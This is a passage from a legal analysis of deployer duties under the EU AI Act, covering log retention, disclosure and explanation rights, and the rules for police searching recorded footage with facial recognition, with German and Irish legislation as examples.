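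Many systems run on the provider's servers. The employer clearly controls logs that it can download or delete through its own account. It probably doesn't control logs that only the provider's engineers can reach, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control. It is harder to say who controls logs that the provider stores and hands over on request. If the provider processes the applicants' data on the employer's instructions, as hosted services usually do under the GDPR, there is a good argument that the employer controls those logs too. The contract should let the employer export the logs at any time, including before its account closes, because a change of supplier could otherwise destroy logs that are only three months old.

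Keeping logs for only six months may be too short if a rejected applicant can still bring a claim. German law has traditionally given applicants two months from receiving a rejection to demand compensation in writing for discrimination, then three months to sue.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2027 | The tool scores the application |
| 31 January 2028 | The applicant receives the rejection |
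| 31 March 2028 | Last day to demand compensation in writing |
| 10 June 2028 | The log is six months old |
| 30 June 2028 | Last day to sue, if the applicant made the demand on 31 March |

An employer that deletes logs after exactly six months would lose this one 20 days before the applicant's deadline to sue. Keeping logs for eight months, in this case until 10 August, would cover the whole period and allow some time for court papers to arrive. If an applicant makes a claim, the employer should keep the relevant logs until the case ends.

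The GDPR, by contrast, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need them, so the employer must be able to justify the period it chooses. The deadline for claims justifies eight months but would hardly justify five years. The employer could keep monthly totals for longer, provided they no longer identify anyone, to see whether the tool's results change over time.

### Special rules for financial institutions

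Article 26 adjusts two of these duties for financial institutions, such as banks and insurers, that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law. An institution that follows those rules is deemed to meet the monitoring obligation. It keeps its logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, presumably for as long as that law prescribes.

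The first adjustment mentions only "the monitoring obligation", so a bank must presumably still report risks and serious incidents and suspend a risky system. Separately, the European Commission's draft would reduce incident reporting for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. Because financial firms already report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, they would have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act. One example is a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects loan applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

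Both adjustments depend on the type of organisation using the system, not on what the system does. Read literally, they also cover a bank's recruitment tool, even though financial governance rules were not really written with job applicants in mind. The rule on supervision is narrower, because financial supervisors act as market surveillance authorities only for AI used in direct connection with financial services. A bank would therefore normally answer to its financial supervisor for credit scoring and to another authority for recruitment.

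### Telling people and explaining decisions

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to an Annex III system that makes or helps to make decisions about them. A hiring tool that only recommends rejections is therefore covered, even if a recruiter always makes the final decision. The duty doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so it would not require a hospital to tell patients about a diagnostic device. For law enforcement, the police data protection directive governs what people are told and allows states to delay or withhold information.

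The article doesn't specify when the notice must be given or what it must contain. Recital 93 recommends stating the system's intended purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mentioning the right to an explanation. The employer could put this on its application form: "We use AI software to compare applications with the job requirements and recommend which to reject. A recruiter makes the final decision. If we reject your application, you may have the right to an explanation." If the overseer checks only a sample of the rejections, the employer can't use the second sentence, because it would be false.

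The notice is general and goes to everyone, including people who get the job. Article 86 separately gives people the right to ask for an explanation of a particular decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used for critical infrastructure, and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Telling a rejected applicant only that the software gave them a low score would not be enough. The deployer might explain that the tool recommended rejection because it found no accounting qualification, and that the overseer agreed.

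The GDPR gives the applicant further rights, whether or not the system is high-risk. She can get a copy of her personal data and have errors corrected, which would help if the tool had missed her qualification. If the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions applies, she can normally also demand human intervention, contest the decision and receive meaningful information about the logic behind it. These rules can apply even if a person signs off on the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

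Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It will therefore probably matter most when a person genuinely makes the decision with the help of AI, since the GDPR's explanation rules for automated decisions may not cover such cases. Article 86 sets no deadline for the deployer's answer, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month. An employer would be wise to answer both kinds of request within a month, while it still has the logs.

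### Cooperating with authorities

Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with the competent authorities in any action those authorities take on the system to implement the Act. This duty applies even when there has been no incident or suspected breach. An authority investigating the provider could ask the employer for logs, test results or an account of how its overseers work. Under EU market surveillance law, the authority can also demand documents and carry out inspections.

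The employer may have to hand over evidence of its own mistakes, such as using the tool for months to score CVs in languages the instructions excluded. Article 26 does not address self-incrimination, so whether the employer could refuse to answer a question would depend on the general protections of EU and national law.

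## Searching recorded images for a suspect: the extra rules for police

Police forces that use high-risk AI systems have the same duties as other deployers, with some allowances for secrecy. Article 26(10) adds rules for post-remote biometric identification, which identifies people from recorded material by comparing biometric data with a database.

Suppose a man robs a jeweller's shop on Tuesday 14 March 2028 and a security camera records his face. The next morning, a detective uploads a still from the recording to facial recognition software. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of a million people the police have photographed in custody. It then lists anyone whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. The list may include the robber, people who merely look like him, or both.

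### Live and recorded images

The Act is much stricter about using the same software to search a live camera feed. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that a real-time system captures and identifies faces live, while a post-remote system works on earlier recordings. Article 5 bans real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with narrow exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes.

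| | Live images (Article 5) | Recorded images (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned in public spaces, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Who may authorise | A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority | A judicial authority, or an administrative body that makes binding decisions which a court can review |
| Starting before authorisation | Only in justified urgency, with a request within 24 hours | Possible without urgency, with a request within 48 hours |
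| Applies | Since February 2025 | From December 2027, or later for some existing systems |

A system counts as real-time if it works "without significant delay", and police cannot avoid the ban by building in a minor delay, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A search of footage from the day before clearly counts as a search of recorded images. The Act does not define a significant delay in minutes or hours, so it is harder to classify a search of half-hour-old footage while the robber may still be nearby.

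The exceptions for live searches apply only where national law provides for them. In July 2026, the German parliament, the Bundestag, voted to let the federal police use live face recognition (taz, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026), but the bill did not get the majority it needed until a second vote in September (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026).

There are good reasons to treat live searches more strictly. They affect everyone who passes the camera, and police may act on a false match within minutes. But a search of recordings can cover months of footage and show where a person has been, so it is not always less intrusive.

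### When police need authorisation

Suppose the first search produces a name, a witness's description supports it, and the man has disappeared. The detective wants to search a week of recordings from the main railway station for his face. This is a targeted search for a person suspected of an offence, so the police must request authorisation, either beforehand or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". The same rule applies to a search for someone already convicted, such as an escaped prisoner, but not to searches for witnesses, victims or missing people.

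If the station search starts at 9 a.m. on Monday 20 March, the police must presumably send their request by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The authority has no deadline for its decision. The software may need only minutes or hours, so the police could have their result before anyone reads the request. The words "without undue delay" should at least stop a force from routinely waiting two days.

Article 26(10), unlike Article 5, does not expressly require the authorising body to be independent. A public prosecutor could therefore qualify, even one directing the investigation, though that reading may not survive a challenge in court. In the 2021 *Prokuratuur* case, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot authorise access to phone traffic and location data. The case concerned a different EU law, but a defendant could argue that the same reasoning applies to face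 searches.

Police must also limit each use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. *Recital 95*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that searches should target particular people, places and times, and use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. Searching a week of recordings from one station might meet this test if the police have reason to think the man left by train, but searching a month of recordings from every station in the country probably would not.

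### Deleting data after a refusal

If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. The search will often have finished by then, so the main duty is deletion. It covers the templates made for the search, the list of matches and any notes of what the search revealed. The police should be able to keep the robbery footage itself, because they obtained it independently of the search. National criminal procedure, not Article 26(10), determines whether a court may hear evidence that the police found by following up a match before the refusal.

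The deletion rule appears to take priority over the duty to keep logs for at least six months, because that minimum gives way to other EU law and the deletion rule is more specific. Under Article 12, the logs of a remote biometric identification system must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Some of this is personal data linked to the search, which is why the two rules seem to conflict.

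The best solution is to delete the images, templates and matches but keep a record of who ran the search, when they ran it, and the authority's refusal to authorise it. Read literally, "personal data" would include the officers' names too, but deleting those would make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful search.

### The exception for a first identification

Police do not need authorisation under Article 26(10) for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective, verifiable facts that connect the person directly to the crime. The detective's first search fits this description well because the footage shows the man committing the robbery and nobody yet knows who he is.

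The exception could therefore cover much of the ordinary work of face recognition units, such as comparing images of a shoplifter, a vandal or a card thief at a cash machine with custody photographs. It applies however minor the offence is. It would not cover a search for everyone who walked past the jeweller's that afternoon, since being nearby does not link a person directly to the offence.

The Act is less clear about how long an identification remains "initial". If the custody database produces no match and the detective tries the driving licence database a week later, the man is still unidentified, so the exception arguably still applies. The same is true if the first search produces the wrong name. A stricter reading would allow only one attempt per offence, but the wording does not clearly require that.

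Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, objected in January 2024 that the Act would let police use retrospective face recognition without a court's approval. She said this was not part of the political agreement reached the month before, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. The final text requires authorisation for some searches, but her objection still applies to first identifications, which need none, and to searches authorised by an administrative body rather than a court.

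The case for the exception is mainly practical. Before the first search, police have an image of a face but don't know whose it is, so a judge could check little beyond whether the footage shows an offence. If a force ran thousands of these searches a year, approval might become a formality. This argument is reasonable for searches of custody photographs but weaker for searches of driving licence photographs or the internet, because most people pictured there have never been suspects.

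The exception removes only the need for authorisation. The police must still limit the search to what is strictly necessary, document it and include it in their annual report. They also need a basis in national law, because EU data protection rules for police allow biometric processing only under strict conditions. The Bundestag's *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), a parliamentary research paper, stresses that complying with Article 26(10) does not replace a separate check against those rules.

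### Untargeted searches

Article 26(10) bans police from using these systems in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine present or foreseeable threat of an offence, or the search for a specific missing person. Running every face from a football match through a database to see who was there would breach the ban, but searching for the person who threw a flare would not.

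The hard cases involve foreseeable threats. Before a high-risk football match, police might search footage of the previous match for known hooligans, saying that more violence is likely. This links the search to a threat, so the ban may not apply. The better argument against the search is that it must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence.

### Why a match is not enough

Police must not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output. To see why, suppose a force runs 1,000 searches, each for a different person. The system misses 5% of the people who are in the database. When the person sought is not in the database, it wrongly matches someone else in 1% of searches.

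| | 200 of the people sought are in the database | 20 of the people sought are in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 190 | 19 |
| False matches | 8 (1% of 800) | About 10 (1% of 980) |
| All matches | 198 | About 29 |
| Share of matches that are false | 4% | 34% |

The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the number of people sought who are actually present differs. A detective who hears that the system has a 1% false-match rate might assume that a match is 99% certain, but in the second case one match in three is wrong.

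A larger database also makes false matches more likely. If the database grew tenfold and the threshold stayed the same, the chance of a false match in each search would rise from 1% to about 9.6%, assuming each comparison carries the same independent risk. If the database still contained only 20 of the people sought, about 94 of 113 matches would then be false. A larger database would normally contain more of the people sought, which would increase the share of correct matches. Police could also raise the threshold, but they would then miss more people. Even so, a match from a huge collection of internet images deserves more suspicion than one from a small set of custody photographs.

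For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law exempts law enforcement from this requirement as disproportionate. This should catch obvious errors, but both people may accept a false match because the software selects people who look alike. Independent evidence, such as phone location data, a fingerprint or a confirmed alibi, is more useful than checking the photograph a third time.

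The Act does not define "solely". An officer who approves every match within seconds adds little to the system's output, so a court could well find that the resulting arrests were based solely on it.

### Police files and annual reports

Deployers must document each use in the "relevant police file", which the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority can ask to see. They must also send both authorities an annual report on their use of these systems. In both cases, they may withhold sensitive operational data, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. This would cover the name of a suspect under surveillance, but would probably not cover the number of searches in a year.

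The Act does not specify what the annual report must contain, and one report may cover several deployments, so a police force could apparently submit little more than a total. To be useful, the report would need to give the number of searches, matches, confirmed identifications and refusals, and how often police relied on the exception for first identifications. Article 26(10) does not require anyone to publish the reports.

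The duty to document applies "regardless of the purpose or deployer", which is puzzling because many deployers have no police files. A supermarket might search its recordings for a known thief, or an asylum office might try to establish who an applicant is. This matters in practice because the German government wants to give both the police and its migration office new search powers, according to *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026).

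The duty could be read as applying only when a police file exists, for example after the supermarket reports a theft, but that would make "regardless of the deployer" almost meaningless. Other deployers would be safer keeping an equivalent record of every search and giving the police a copy if a case follows. They must also submit annual reports, since that duty is not limited to police. The supermarket may not be allowed to run the search at all, because the GDPR prohibits most biometric identification by private companies.

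### Germany: a prosecutor's order for every search

Member states may adopt stricter laws on post-remote identification, but not looser ones. A German bill of 1 July, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), is stricter in some respects. It would add a section 98d to the Code of Criminal Procedure, letting investigators use software to compare faces, voices and other biometric data from a criminal case with publicly accessible material on the internet. At present they may search the internet only by hand, with ordinary search engines.

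Under the bill, the offence would have to be of considerable significance, and other methods would have to be much harder or hopeless. A prosecutor would order each search. In an emergency, police investigators could start one themselves but would need the prosecutor's decision within 48 hours, whereas the AI Act requires only a request for authorisation in that time. The bill has no exception for first identifications, and it requires an order for searches for witnesses as well as suspects.

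The German Judges' Association supports these rules, including the ordering procedure (DRB (2026)). The civil rights organisation GFF sees serious problems with them under the German constitution and EU law. At a parliamentary hearing on three related bills on 21 September, opinions ranged from support to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Parliament does not appear to have voted on section 98d since.

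The bill's explanatory notes rely on Article 26(10) for the duty to delete data after a prosecutor's refusal, but they are based on the article's original start date of August 2026, which has since been postponed. If the bill became law before December 2027, investigators would have to rely on general data protection law and the bill's own deletion rule, which lets them keep data that provide a concrete lead.

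A more basic difficulty is that the bill rules out a permanent database of faces from the internet. The Bundestag's research paper on earlier drafts cites three experts and a study commissioned by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They agreed that searching the internet for a face is not practicable without some kind of database, because crawling it afresh for each case could take months or years. Article 5 bans using AI to build face databases through untargeted scraping, but not using conventional software to do so. Whether police could lawfully use section 98d may therefore depend on how they, or their supplier, collect the images.

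### Ireland: "analysis" without authorisation

Ireland has taken a different approach. The Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* allows police to carry out "biometric analysis" of recordings obtained in an investigation. The term excludes comparing a face with a database of named people, so the Act does not authorise the detective's first search. It does allow police to search recorded footage for an identified suspect, as in the station search. The Act dates from 16 July and takes effect when the justice minister orders it.

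The Irish Act limits most analysis to offences punishable by at least five years in prison, and requires police personnel to review the results and the police commissioner to keep a list of uses. It does not require authorisation by a court or any other outside body. McLaughlin (2025), in *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, a parliamentary digest, notes that the bill placed the new power under review by a designated judge. The judge reviews how the power operates, which does not replace approval of individual searches. McLaughlin also warns that it was unclear how the EU AI Act would classify "biometric analysis".

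Critics consider the new term a way around Article 26(10). Róisín Á Costello of Trinity College Dublin and Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said it conflicts with EU law, and Senator Alice-Mary Higgins called it a way to "sidestep" the EU safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. Jim O'Callaghan, the justice minister, replied that analysis only filters and sorts material, while identification requires a database. He also accepted that the AI Act applies directly, whatever the Irish parliament decides.

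If searching footage for a known face is post-remote biometric identification under EU law, Irish police will need authorisation once Article 26(10) applies. The minister can argue that it isn't, because the Act's definition refers to comparison with a "reference database". But Recital 95 expressly describes searches of a closed set of video footage, and software that extracts thousands of faces from a week of recordings arguably creates such a database.

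*Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, an opinion piece in the newsletter The Gist, warns that foreign police forces will send footage to Ireland to avoid needing authorisation at home, since the Irish Act allows analysis for them even in minor cases. This would work only if the minister's reading is correct, because Article 26(10) binds Irish police too. Until the Court of Justice decides the point, a force that wants its evidence to stand up in court is safer requesting authorisation.
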